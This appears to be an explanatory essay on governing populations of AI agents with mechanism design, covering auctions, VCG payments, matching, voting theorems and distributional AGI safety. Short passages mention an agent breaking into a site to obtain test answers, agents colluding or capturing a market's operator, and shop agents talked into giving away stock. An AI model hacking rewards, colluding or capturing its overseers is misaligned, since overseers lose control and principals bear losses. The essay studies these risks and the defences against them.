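# Steering populations of AI agents with incentive-compatible institutions, and whether this avoids a collective agent

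## The proposal and the argument for it

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as searching the web, writing code, sending messages or buying things. These agents increasingly deal with one another, and some researchers propose to govern them with tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people whose interests differ. A designer would set up auctions, payments, penalties and matching rules (which pair agents with tasks or partners) so that each agent serves the designer's aim by pursuing its own. These researchers hope to get good behaviour from a whole population without having to make every agent good, and without forming one collective agent with goals of its own.

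### An auction for computing time

A company that runs a large language model sometimes receives more requests than its machines can serve at once, and has to decide which go first. Most large providers sell two or three fixed tiers of priority. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the tiers with bidding. Bidders state how much they value moving a request from the back of the queue to the front, and moving it part of the way counts for a proportionate share of that value. Harris and colleagues also designed an "autobidding" software agent that takes a budget from a user and bids on the user's behalf.

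In a simple example, three agents each work for a different person and have one request waiting. A place at the front is worth 12 cents to agent A's owner, 6 cents to B's and 3 cents to C's. The middle place is worth half as much to each owner, and the last place is worth nothing. Serving them in the order A, B, C yields the largest total value, 12 + 3 + 0 = 15 cents. Each agent pays for the loss that its bid imposes on the others. If A had bid nothing, B would have gone first and C second, for a combined value of 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 cents. With A in front, their combined value is only 3 cents, so A pays the difference of 4.5 cents and has a net gain of 7.5 cents. B pays 1.5 cents for keeping C out of the middle place, and C pays nothing because it displaces nobody.

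Each agent does best by bidding truthfully. Suppose A tries to save money by bidding 5 instead of 12. It drops behind B and pays 1.5 cents for a place worth 6, so it gains 4.5 cents instead of 7.5. A bid of 7 would have changed nothing, because A's bid affects its charge only by changing the order. Overbidding can also lose money. If C bids 7 to overtake B, it pays 3 cents for a place worth only 1.5 to C's owner.

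The auction is an *institution*, meaning a set of rules, with some means of applying them, that determines what agents may do and what results from their actions. A *mechanism* is an institution described formally, by listing the messages or actions open to each agent and the outcome and payments that each combination produces. Here the messages are bids and the outcome is an order of service. The *designer* is the person or body that chooses the rules to achieve some aim. Here the provider is the designer, and its aim is to maximize the total value to users, which economists call welfare. The *participants* are the agents that bid, and the person or firm behind each one is its *principal*. Rules are *incentive-compatible* when each participant does best by reporting truthfully and doing what the designer intends. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no participant gains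 by changing only its own strategy. Truthful bidding by A, B and C is an unusually robust equilibrium because each agent's best bid is the truthful one whatever the other two do.

Requests that begin with the same text take less computation to serve back to back, because the machine can reuse stored work, so Harris and colleagues let bids change the order only in ways that preserve this reuse. In their experiments, the auction raised welfare over a scheduler that ignored bids by 12 to 18.6 per cent when users' valuations were independent of one another, and by up to 100 per cent when they were not. It reached about 80 per cent of the welfare of a pure highest-bid-first order, which made the average wait as much as twelve times longer. The guarantee of truthfulness covers only one batch of requests at a time. An agent with a fixed monthly budget may run out of money if it bids truthfully in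 every batch, so the autobidder scales its bids up or down as it goes. When different agents scale by different amounts, requests can be served in the wrong order, which reduces welfare.

*Alignment* is broader than welfare in a queue. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with the intentions, preferences and values of their designers and, more broadly, of the people who use them or are affected by them. A *group agent* is a collective that has beliefs and goals of its own, beyond those of its members, and acts on them with some consistency; a company is the usual example. An *aggregate* is a collection, like the three bidders in the queue, whose joint result follows from its members' separate choices and which has no beliefs or goals of its own.

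### From markets inside computers to markets of agents

In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed that programs on a computer bid for each slice of the processor's time. They preferred a second-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If winners pay their own bids, a program gains by guessing the next-highest bid and going just above it, which benefits no one. Under the second-price rule, it only needs to work out what the slice is worth to it. On a computer, a program that is always outbid never runs, so it never gets the chance to raise its bid. Drexler and Miller solved this with "escalators", which automatically raise a bid the longer it waits.

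A companion paper, Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988), gave the general theory. It called such systems "agoric", after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Miller and Drexler had in mind software spread across many machines and serving different owners with different goals, with prices coordinating it. They wrote that letting programs decide for themselves how to use resources makes sense only if something leads the programs towards decisions that serve the general interest, and they thought well-functioning prices could. They also expected some small programs to join into "firms" with central direction inside, because haggling over every small transaction uses more resources than it saves. On this account, a market that starts as a crowd of separate traders may not stay that way.

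In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) applied game theory to negotiation between computer systems built by different parties. They looked for protocols that limit manipulation. They imagined that manufacturers would agree on such protocols in advance, and then each would program its machines to serve its own customers' interests.

By 2025 the participants had changed. Miller and Drexler had to ask whether programs as simple as those of 1988 could take part in a market at all. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that the company says can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.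 The same month, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) described a small working market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted for about five minutes with the company's model Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to haggle with other people's agents. The agents ranked pairs of books as their owners would 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

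Funders were offering money for this research before either of these. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced, with several partners, up to $10 million for research on populations of agents, arguing that most safety evaluations still examine models in isolation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks, in the *Economic Theory and Game Theory* part of its research agenda, for mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria, and it funds the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to work on them. The funders are partly preparing for future systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* acknowledges that most present-day cases are teams of agents under a single principal, and that ecosystems with many owners are only beginning to appear. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual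 Agent Economies* for starting now because, on the current path, an economy of agents will form by accident, without anyone having designed its rules.

### General intelligence out of many parts

The scenario behind much of this work comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by an overlapping team. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any task that humans routinely do. Safety research has mostly pictured AGI as a single system that one developer builds, tests and then releases. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first arrive as a patchwork network of agents. No single agent would be general, but together they would have general ability by delegating to and buying from one another.

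The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to analyse the trend. A then writes the summary. None of the four could have produced the report alone. The economic argument for expecting more of this is that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Shared communication standards let agents find and use each other's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator.

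It would also be easy to miss, because a developer can test a single system before release, but no one is in a position to test a network that no one set out to build. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve, across many fields, problems that no member could solve alone, and for tightly connected clusters that persist. The worry remains even if individual agents become generally capable, since those agents may interact too.

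The paper allows for two ways of organising a patchwork. Agents could form something like an automated firm, a group agent with aims distinct from those of its members. Or they could interact as traders do in a financial market, where prices combine many separate decisions and give the market a capacity that no individual trader has.

In response, the paper proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. The market rules are the primary layer. One rule applies to agents that add entries to a shared database. Near-duplicate entries make everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive, so an agent pays a fee that rises with the similarity of each new entry to existing ones. As in the computing auction, the agent pays for the burden it places on others. Another rule requires an agent to post a bond before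 it takes on a high-stakes task, and to forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a system of many agents may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions even when they cannot see how an AI reasons. They have no experimental evidence for this, and many of their proposed measures do not yet exist in working form.

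### The argument in five premises

No one paper states the whole case. Assembled from the work above, it runs as follows.

1. Rules exist under which self-interested choices produce the designer's aim. For three requests in a queue they plainly do, but most things that people want from AI agents are harder to write down than an order of service.
2. AI agents respond to incentives as those rules assume. The auction's guarantee concerns bidders that know what a place in the queue is worth, care about the charge, and can find their best bid.
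3. A population steered in this way is not a group agent, and this makes it safer. There are two claims here, one about what the population is and one about which kind of thing is more dangerous, and either could be true without the other.
4. The aim achieved is one that deserves the name alignment. The auction maximises willingness to pay, which also depends on how much money people have.
5. The rules stay in force against strategic participants. Agents may collude, bid under false names, or gain influence over whoever runs the market. Tomašev and colleagues themselves leave this last danger open, and their list of possible captors includes the patchwork AGI itself.

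If premises 1, 2 and 5 hold, the designer gets the intended result and keeps getting it. Premise 4 is needed to give anyone else a reason to welcome that result. The comparison with a single powerful system depends on premise 3, though a provider could reject that premise and still find auctions a sensible way to allocate processors. Premise 3 is also tied to premise 5, because participants that coordinate well enough to defeat the rules are partway to acting as a single agent.

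### Rules and training

Alignment work usually tries to shape the agent itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. The aim is an agent with good values, or at least reliable good habits. The AI governance specialist Séb Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, argues in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that institutions change the problem from a psychological one into a constitutional one. A company has budgets, audits and separate departments that check each other, so it does not rely only on its employees being good at heart.

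Krier's main reason is that many different developers will build the agents. Some developers' training methods will contain bugs, some developers will be reckless, and a few will build malicious agents on purpose. Even a careful laboratory cannot fix the values of an agent that someone else trained. Rules are also quicker to change than models, because an operator can add a checker or audit more often without another training run. Suppose an agent is told to solve a test problem and breaks into the site that holds the answers. If a checker inspects the record of the agent's steps and accepts only solutions reached by the intended route, the break-in is useless to the agent, whatever its motives. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) make a similar point about motives in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, noting that an auctioneer raises revenue without a satisfactory theory of how the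 human brain produces choices.

Good values in each agent may not be enough. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, compares the tools and resources that agents share to a common pasture. Agents that seem aligned when judged individually can still overuse these shared resources or leave the upkeep to others.

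Almost none of these authors want to stop training agents to behave well. Krier calls the alignment of models necessary but arguably insufficient, and Pierucci and colleagues present their institutions as a complement to training by human feedback. Tomašev and colleagues go further and make individual alignment a condition of entry to the market. They also accept that the market rules work only as well as the agents under them allow. On this view, the role of institutions is to catch failures that training misses. Most proponents don't make the stronger claim that good rules could remove the need to make every agent good. That claim requires the rules to work on agents that are indifferent or hostile to the designer's aim, so it depends mostly on premises 2 and 5.

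## What auctions, matching rules and payments can guarantee

Premise 1 is about the rules alone, and whether it holds depends on the aim. Economists have studied the question since the 1960s and have proved that suitable rules exist for some aims and cannot exist for others. Their theorems assume participants who know what they want and choose well. Premise 2 concerns whether AI agents fit that description.

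### Two grades of truthfulness

Suppose each agent reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it, and the rules turn the reports into an outcome and a payment from each agent. Write v for one agent's true valuation, w for any other valuation it might report instead, and r for the reports of everyone else. If the agent is truthful, the rules select outcome x(v, r) and charge it p(v, r). If it reports w, they select x(w, r) and charge p(w, r). The rules are *strategy-proof* if, for each agent,

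v(x(v, r)) − p(v, r) ≥ v(x(w, r)) − p(w, r), for every v, w and r.

The left side is the agent's net gain from the truth and the right side is its net gain from the lie, both measured by the agent's true values. Because the inequality holds for every r, the truth is the agent's best report whether the other participants are honest, cunning or malfunctioning, so the agent doesn't need to predict what they will do.

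*Bayesian* incentive compatibility is weaker. It requires the inequality to hold only on average over the valuations that the agent thinks the others may have, and only if the others are truthful. Once the agent sees what the others reported, it may find that it would have done better by lying. The designer also has to know roughly what the agents believe about one another, which is hard when many different developers built them.

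### The second-price auction

The standard strategy-proof rule is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) proposed it, and Drexler and Miller preferred it for processor time. Suppose three agents value an hour of computing at 10, 7 and 4 dollars. If all three bid truthfully, the first agent wins, pays 7 dollars and gains 3. If the second agent instead bids 11 dollars to win, it pays 10 for something it values at 7 and loses 3.

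To prove this, let m be the highest bid among an agent's rivals. If the agent wins, it pays m, which it can't influence, so its bid only decides whether it buys at that price. It should buy when its value is above m, and a bid equal to its value wins in exactly those cases. Bidding above or below its value changes the result only when m lies between the bid and the value. In that case, a higher bid makes the agent buy at a loss, and a lower bid makes it miss a profitable purchase.

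Vickrey also worked out how far below their values agents should bid when the winner pays its own bid and there are N bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each should bid (N − 1)/N of its value, so two bidders would each bid half. The item still goes to whoever values it most when the bidders are alike in this way, but it can go to a bidder who values it less if some are more likely than others to value it highly.

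The argument for truthful bidding in a second-price auction assumes that bidders do not collude, that the auctioneer reports the second-highest bid honestly, and that each agent's value does not depend on what the others know. If agents are bidding for a dataset of uncertain quality, for example, a rival's high bid is evidence that the data are good, and an agent that has not seen that bid has no settled value to report.

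### Charging each agent for its effect on the others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the idea from one item to any set of outcomes. The designer collects the valuations, selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, and charges agent i

pᵢ = (the others' best total value without i) − (the others' total value in the chosen outcome).

In the auction for an hour of computing, the other agents could have received a total value of 7 without the winner but receive 0 with it, so the winner pays the difference, 7. The same formula gave the 4.5 cents that agent A paid in the priority queue.

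An agent's net gain is its own value for the chosen outcome minus the charge. This equals everyone's total value for that outcome, including the agent's, minus the best total the others could have reached without the agent. The agent's report can't change the subtracted term, so the agent does best when the designer picks the outcome with the highest total. The designer already tries to do this using the reported values, so an honest report leads to the outcome that is best for the agent, and a lie can't improve on it. The agent doesn't have to care about the others, because the payment makes their gains and losses part of its own net gain.

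Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, reached this result by considering a large company whose division managers know things that the head of the company does not. A manager may do better for the division by sending the head false information. Groves let each division keep its own profit and added the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make, given the messages received, minus a constant. He proved that managers then send accurate information and take the decisions that are best for the company, "as if they formed a team", even though each cares only about their own pay. The head doesn't have to check whether the messages are true, or know which decisions were right, as would be necessary if managers were paid a wage only for right decisions.

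The same payments work for a yes-or-no decision that affects everyone. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) studies this case. Suppose three agents share a tool, and an upgrade would be worth +5, +2 and −4 to them after each has paid its share of the cost. The total is +3, so the upgrade should go ahead. The first agent pays 2, because the other two lose 2 between them from an upgrade that they would have rejected without the first agent. The other two pay nothing, since neither changes the decision. If the third agent exaggerates and reports −8, it stops the upgrade but must pay 7 for what the others lose, which is more than the loss of 4 it avoids.

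The third agent still loses 4 when it reports honestly, and no one compensates it. Under strategy-proof rules no agent gains by lying, but some may be worse off than if the mechanism did not exist. Green and Laffont also point out that in a large population a single report hardly ever changes the decision. Reporting truthfully is still best, but the incentive to do so becomes very weak. An agent that must compute its own valuation might reasonably not bother.

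### Matching without money

A designer that assigns agents to tasks may be unable or unwilling to charge them. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013, reprinted from 1962) describes a procedure called deferred acceptance that uses only rankings. For example, there might be three agents and three tasks, each task with an owner who ranks the agents.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
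|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | Z |
| Agent B | Y | X | Z |
| Agent C | X | Y | Z |
| Owner of X | B | A | C |
| Owner of Y | A | B | C |
| Owner of Z | A | B | C |

In the first round, every agent applies for its favourite task. A and C apply for X, and B applies for Y. The owner of X prefers A, so C is rejected. A's place at X and B's place at Y are provisional. In the second round, C applies for Y, but its owner prefers to keep B. In the third round, C applies for Z. Every task now has an agent, so the places become final. A does X, B does Y and C does Z.

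This assignment is *stable*, meaning that no agent and task owner would both prefer each other to their current matches. C would like X or Y, but their owners prefer the agents they already have. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always ends in a stable assignment, within n² − 2n + 2 rounds for n agents and n tasks. They also proved that every applicant does at least as well as it would in any other stable assignment.

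They did not discuss lying. Proofs from the early 1980s showed that ranking honestly is the best strategy for the side that applies, and Roth reviews the large literature that followed. Intuitively, an agent risks nothing by trying its favourite task first, because a refusal does not harm its chances with the next one. A full proof also has to rule out the possibility that a lie sets off a chain of refusals that ends up helping the liar. In the example, C cannot get X or Y no matter what list it submits.

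The owners have no such guarantee. Suppose the owner of X falsely ranks C above A. In the first round, X's owner now holds C and refuses A. A applies for Y, whose owner prefers A and drops B. B then applies for X, whose owner prefers B and drops C. C applies for Y, is refused, and gets Z after five rounds, the most that three agents and three tasks can need. By lying, the owner of X gets its first choice instead of its second. No procedure that always gives a stable assignment can make honesty the best strategy for both agents and owners.

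This matters less if the designer sets the rankings on the task side, for example by test scores or waiting times, because then no task owner can lie about them. If the task owners are agents too, the designer has to choose which side will have no incentive to lie. If agents pair off among themselves, a stable result may not exist. Gale and Shapley give the example of four roommates. The first most wants to share with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first, and all three rank the fourth last. Whoever has to share with the fourth will want to leave, and one of the other two will always be willing to take them in.

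### The revelation principle

So far the agents have only reported their valuations, but real markets also involve haggling, repeated offers and bluffing. By the *revelation principle*, any result that a mechanism produces in equilibrium, however elaborate the mechanism, can also be produced by one that asks for valuations directly and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the revelation principle in a paragraph. The designer asks each agent for its valuation in confidence, works out what the agent would have done in the original game with that valuation, and carries out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the designer, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different valuation, so the original game was not in equilibrium. For example, when two bidders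 with evenly spread values compete in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, each bids half their value. In the equivalent direct mechanism, they report their values and the designer halves them.

The principle is mainly a tool for proofs. To prove that no procedure can achieve an aim, one only has to prove that no honest direct mechanism can. Nobel Prize (2007), the prize committee's account of the field for general readers, credits the principle with greatly simplifying the analysis of mechanism design problems. Bergemann and colleagues have since proved a version for AI agents that take actions as well as send reports, and that can hide their abilities but not fake them.

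The principle has three limits. It only converts one mechanism into another, so it does not imply that a good mechanism exists for a given aim. It assumes that the designer will keep to the announced rules after hearing everyone's private information, although the designer may then be tempted to use that information against the participants. It also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others.

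### Voting

Many of the things a designer might want from a population are joint decisions, such as which plan to follow or which safety standard to adopt. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved a theorem that limits how these decisions can be made without payments, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result independently in 1975. Suppose a rule always selects one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and the agents may rank those options in any order. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, in which one agent's favourite among those options wins whatever the rest want.

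Simple voting can give an agent a reason to lie. Five agents choose between plans P, Q and R by naming one each, and P wins ties. Two agents favour P, two favour Q, and the fifth likes R best and P least. If everyone is honest, P and Q tie and P wins. If the fifth agent votes for Q instead, Q wins by three votes to two, a result it prefers to P. A more elaborate ballot will not solve this problem, because Gibbard's theorem shows that an agent can always gain by lying under some pattern of preferences. The theorem covers any procedure with fixed options for each player, whether or not it looks like a vote.

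Randomness does not help much. If a lottery is strategy-proof and never selects an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it amounts to drawing an agent at random and letting it decide. Restricting what agents can want helps much more. With only two options, majority voting is strategy-proof. If the decision is a single number, such as a limit on requests per minute, and each agent wants it as near as possible to its own ideal, the designer can ask for the ideals and take the middle one. An agent whose ideal is above the middle can change the result only by reporting a number below the middle, which moves the limit away from its ideal.

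The theorem also doesn't apply to deferred acceptance when preferences are restricted so that each agent cares only about its own task. VCG relies on a restriction too, which is that everyone prefers to pay less and an agent can accept a worse decision in exchange for a smaller payment. An incentive designer therefore first needs to know whether the agents, or their principals, have something like money at stake.

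### Balancing the books

VCG is strategy-proof and selects the outcome with the highest total value, but its payments rarely add up to zero. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every strategy-proof rule that always selects this outcome must use Groves payments, which differ from VCG's only by an amount that depends on the other agents' reports. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended this result to cases where the designer can rule out many valuations in advance, as long as the remaining ones form a connected range.

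It follows that no such rule can always balance its budget. Suppose two agents are deciding on a shared upgrade, which each might value at +1 or −1. Under a Groves rule, each agent receives the other's reported value if the upgrade goes ahead, plus a top-up that depends only on the other's report. If both report +1, the upgrade goes ahead and they receive 2 in total before top-ups, so the top-ups must sum to −2 to balance the budget. In the other three combinations, the payments before top-ups sum to 0, so the top-ups must also sum to 0. The top-ups when both report +1 and those when both report −1 must therefore add up to −2. But the two mixed cases contain the same four top-ups, and there they must add up to 0, so no choice of top-ups balances the budget in all four cases.

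How much this matters depends on whether someone outside the mechanism can take the surplus or cover the deficit. The provider that auctions computing keeps the payments. A group of agents that runs its own shared resource has no such outsider, and returning the money to its members may give them a reason to lie again. Green and Laffont suggested asking only a random sample of members for their preferences and having everyone else absorb any surplus or deficit. In their model, the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population, so a population a thousand times larger needs at most about ten times as many respondents.

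Another option is to accept Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker requirement. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had found rules that meet it, select the best outcome and balance the budget. Under these rules, however, an agent that already knows its own valuation may expect to lose by taking part. A company can order its own agents to take part anyway, but an open marketplace cannot.

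### Two traders

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied voluntary trade between an agent that owns an item and another that may want to buy it. Each agent knows its own value for the item but only the range of possible values for the other. The two values are independent, any value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. They proved that no mechanism can then have all four of these properties: honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium, neither agent expects to lose by taking part, no outsider adds money, and the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the owner does. By the revelation principle, the result covers every form of haggling two software agents could devise.

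VCG shows why. The rule must charge the buyer only what the item is worth to the seller, so that the buyer gains nothing by understating its value, and must pay the seller what the item is worth to the buyer, so that the seller gains nothing by overstating. Each side then receives the whole gain from the trade, so someone else has to provide a subsidy equal to that gain. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6 on average, the same as the average gain from trade.

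Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. In one type of auction, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with value s asks ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. They therefore trade only if b exceeds s by at least ¼. For example, with values in hundreds of dollars, two personal agents might use this auction for a bicycle worth 40 dollars to the seller and 60 to the buyer. The seller asks for about 51.70 and the buyer offers about 48.30, so they don't trade, even though trading would have made them 20 dollars better off in total.

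Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, with these evenly spread values, no voluntary unsubsidised procedure yields larger gains on average. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail, but these have the least to gain, so the traders still obtain 27/32, about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. A designer could also announce a price of ½ and let each side accept or refuse it. This is strategy-proof, requires no calculation from the agents, and captures 75 per cent of the possible gains. McAfee proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) that a well-chosen fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

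The theorem also depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) found that full efficiency is sometimes possible when an item's value to a trader depends on how much money the trader has. For agent markets, the number of traders probably matters most. The paper lists a series of proofs, from 1985 onwards, that the efficiency loss vanishes as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

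A platform that runs the market may not want to minimise the loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite derived the most profitable mechanism for a broker who controls the only route to a trade. If the buyer's and seller's values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ½. This halves the total possible gains from trade, even counting the broker's profit. Premise 1 is true of this broker, because no other rules would achieve the broker's aim better.

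### One good equilibrium among several

A strategy-proof rule can have bad equilibria as well as the honest one. In the earlier example, three agents value an hour of computing at 10, 7 and 4. Suppose the agent with value 7 bids 11 and the other two bid zero, so it wins and pays nothing. The agent with value 10 could win only by bidding more than 11, and would then pay 11 for something worth 10 to it. This is an equilibrium because no agent gains by changing only its own bid, but the hour goes to the agent with value 7 instead of the one with value 10.

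Economists call an aim *partially* implemented if at least one equilibrium achieves it and *fully* implemented if all of them do. If every equilibrium counts, the second-price auction implements its aim only partially. But the agent with value 10 has no reason to bid zero, since a bid of 10 can never do worse and may do better. This argument doesn't work for rules that are only Bayesian incentive-compatible, because honesty is then best only if the others are honest too. A population that has settled into some other pattern may stay in it.

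Designers can sometimes eliminate the bad equilibria by building more elaborate games. *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) reviews such work and describes its results as more encouraging than those for strategy-proof rules. For instance, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard constructed games for funding shared goods in which every equilibrium is efficient. Eric Maskin found a condition that every fully implementable aim must satisfy. Suppose an outcome is right in one situation, and in a second situation no agent prefers any alternative to that outcome that it did not already prefer in the first. The outcome must then be right in the second situation too. With three or more agents, this condition is also nearly sufficient for full implementation.

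The drawback is that the agents must reach an equilibrium, usually by knowing or learning one another's preferences, whereas a second-price bidder needs to know only its own. The theory is also unfinished for AI agents. Bergemann and colleagues call robust full implementation important but leave it to future work, so their results show that good equilibria exist but do not rule out bad ones.

### The aims within reach

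Premise 1 is best supported when the aim is total value to the participants, they can pay, and someone outside can absorb the money. Allocating computing time, bandwidth or access to data fits these conditions well. The aim can also include the interests of people who are not participants. Green and Laffont mention that a government can enter its own process as an artificial player whose valuation is minus the cost of the project. Similarly, a designer could enter a valuation of −50 for any outcome it expects to do $50 of harm to bystanders. The agents would still do best by being truthful, and the mechanism would select a harmful outcome only if its value to the participants exceeded the harm.

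In general, strategy-proof payments can support only a narrow class of rules. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, with three or more outcomes and no restriction on valuations, every strategy-proof rule that can select each outcome maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values plus a fixed amount for each outcome. Making the worst-off participant as well off as possible does not have that form, so no strategy-proof payments can achieve it across all valuations. Other rules are strategy-proof in narrower settings, even without money. For example, agents can be matched to tasks by rank, choose between two options by majority, or settle on a number by taking the middle proposal.

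Premise 1 fails when a group makes an open-ended choice among several joint plans and no one can make payments. It also fails when a self-financing group requires a strategy-proof rule that always chooses the best outcome. It fails for voluntary trade between two parties too, but by a margin that a designer can often accept.

All of these results concern outcomes that the designer can choose and describe once the agents have submitted their reports, such as the order in which agents are served. They don't cover whether code is free of hidden flaws, because that depends on what an agent did while it worked, and a designer that cannot recognise a flaw cannot attach a payment to it.

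## Whether AI agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes

The proofs for auctions and matching rules assume that a single participant has a valuation, makes a report, receives the outcome and pays the bill. With an AI agent, the principal receives the outcome and pays, but the goal that guides the agent's choices is in its instructions, which the principal or a software company wrote. Training also gives the model dispositions that may not appear in the instructions, such as an eagerness to please whoever it deals with. Premise 2 holds only if payments and penalties affect whichever of these drives the agent's behaviour.

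### Where a fine lands

Suppose a marketplace fines an agent 50 dollars for selling a dataset with invented entries, and the agent does not care about money. The firm that deployed the agent pays the fine and does care, and it can rewrite the instructions, switch to another model or withdraw the agent. To do this, it has to notice the fine, work out what caused it and have something better to switch to. The firm also makes these corrections between jobs, so the fine changes nothing for the agent during a job.

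Within a job, whether the fine matters to an agent depends on its instructions. An agent told to maximise profit after fines has a reason to weigh the 50-dollar fine against what the invented entries would earn. An agent told to sell as many datasets as possible by Friday has no such reason, unless the fines use up a budget it needs.

A payment can change an agent's trained dispositions only if someone feeds the results back into training. Even without that, a model with a habit of respecting rules may stop inventing entries when it reads about the fine, because the fine marks the conduct as forbidden. This would help the marketplace, but mechanism design relies on agents responding to the size of the fine. A designer could tell the two responses apart by varying the amount. If 5 dollars deters the agent as well as 500 does, the agent is following a norm rather than weighing a price, and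 VCG payments, which steer agents through the exact size of the charge, would have little effect on it.

Dispositions can also override instructions. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the safety-evaluation company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop and made it responsible for setting prices and avoiding bankruptcy. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and orders for other metal items followed. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted on Willison's blog, that the agent, in its "zeal" to respond to customers, quoted prices without doing any research and sold at a loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. In both cases the shop's backers bore the loss, and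 the agent kept obliging customers.

Developers may also want an agent to show restraint when negotiating. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. An agent with such restraint might get less for its principal than it could have. A theorem about self-interested bidders does not allow for this.

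Even a faithful agent acts on its own estimates, within limits that its principal set beforehand. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each give an agent a mandate, such as a spending cap or a minimum gain. Trade can fail even when both have chosen the same fairness rule. For example, suppose an item costs the seller 20 dollars, and both principals want to split the gain equally. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth 60 to the buyer and asks for 40. The buyer's agent estimates 40 and offers 30, so they don't trade. On the buyer's own estimate, any price between 20 and 40 would leave both sides better off, so both principals had an incentive to agree, but neither agent had permission to act on it.

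### What "AI preferences" could mean

Bergemann and colleagues write the agent's payoff as the sum of its own preferences and a reward that the designer sets, and they consider what those preferences might be.

On a literal reading, an AI agent's preferences are the rewards from its training. Developers first reward a model for predicting the next word or word fragment, then modify those rewards in complicated ways, so the resulting preferences are opaque. Bergemann and colleagues think that the models are optimising for something even if no one knows what, and they treat the designer as uncertain about it. For a marketplace fine to work on this reading, the model's objective has to include the fine or something the fine affects, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

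On a metaphorical reading, "AI preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If an agent's choices are consistent and stable, an economist can describe it *as if* it were maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it, as economists often do with people and firms. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make AI systems more coherent, because erratic agents are worth less. But the designer's payment must still affect the agent's choices, and an agent could be perfectly consistent while ignoring money.

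The word can also mean the preferences that an agent ought to act on. When an agent bids or trades for a principal, it ought to act on the principal's preferences. Honest reporting then serves the principal only if the agent has understood what the principal wants, and no payment rule can ensure that.

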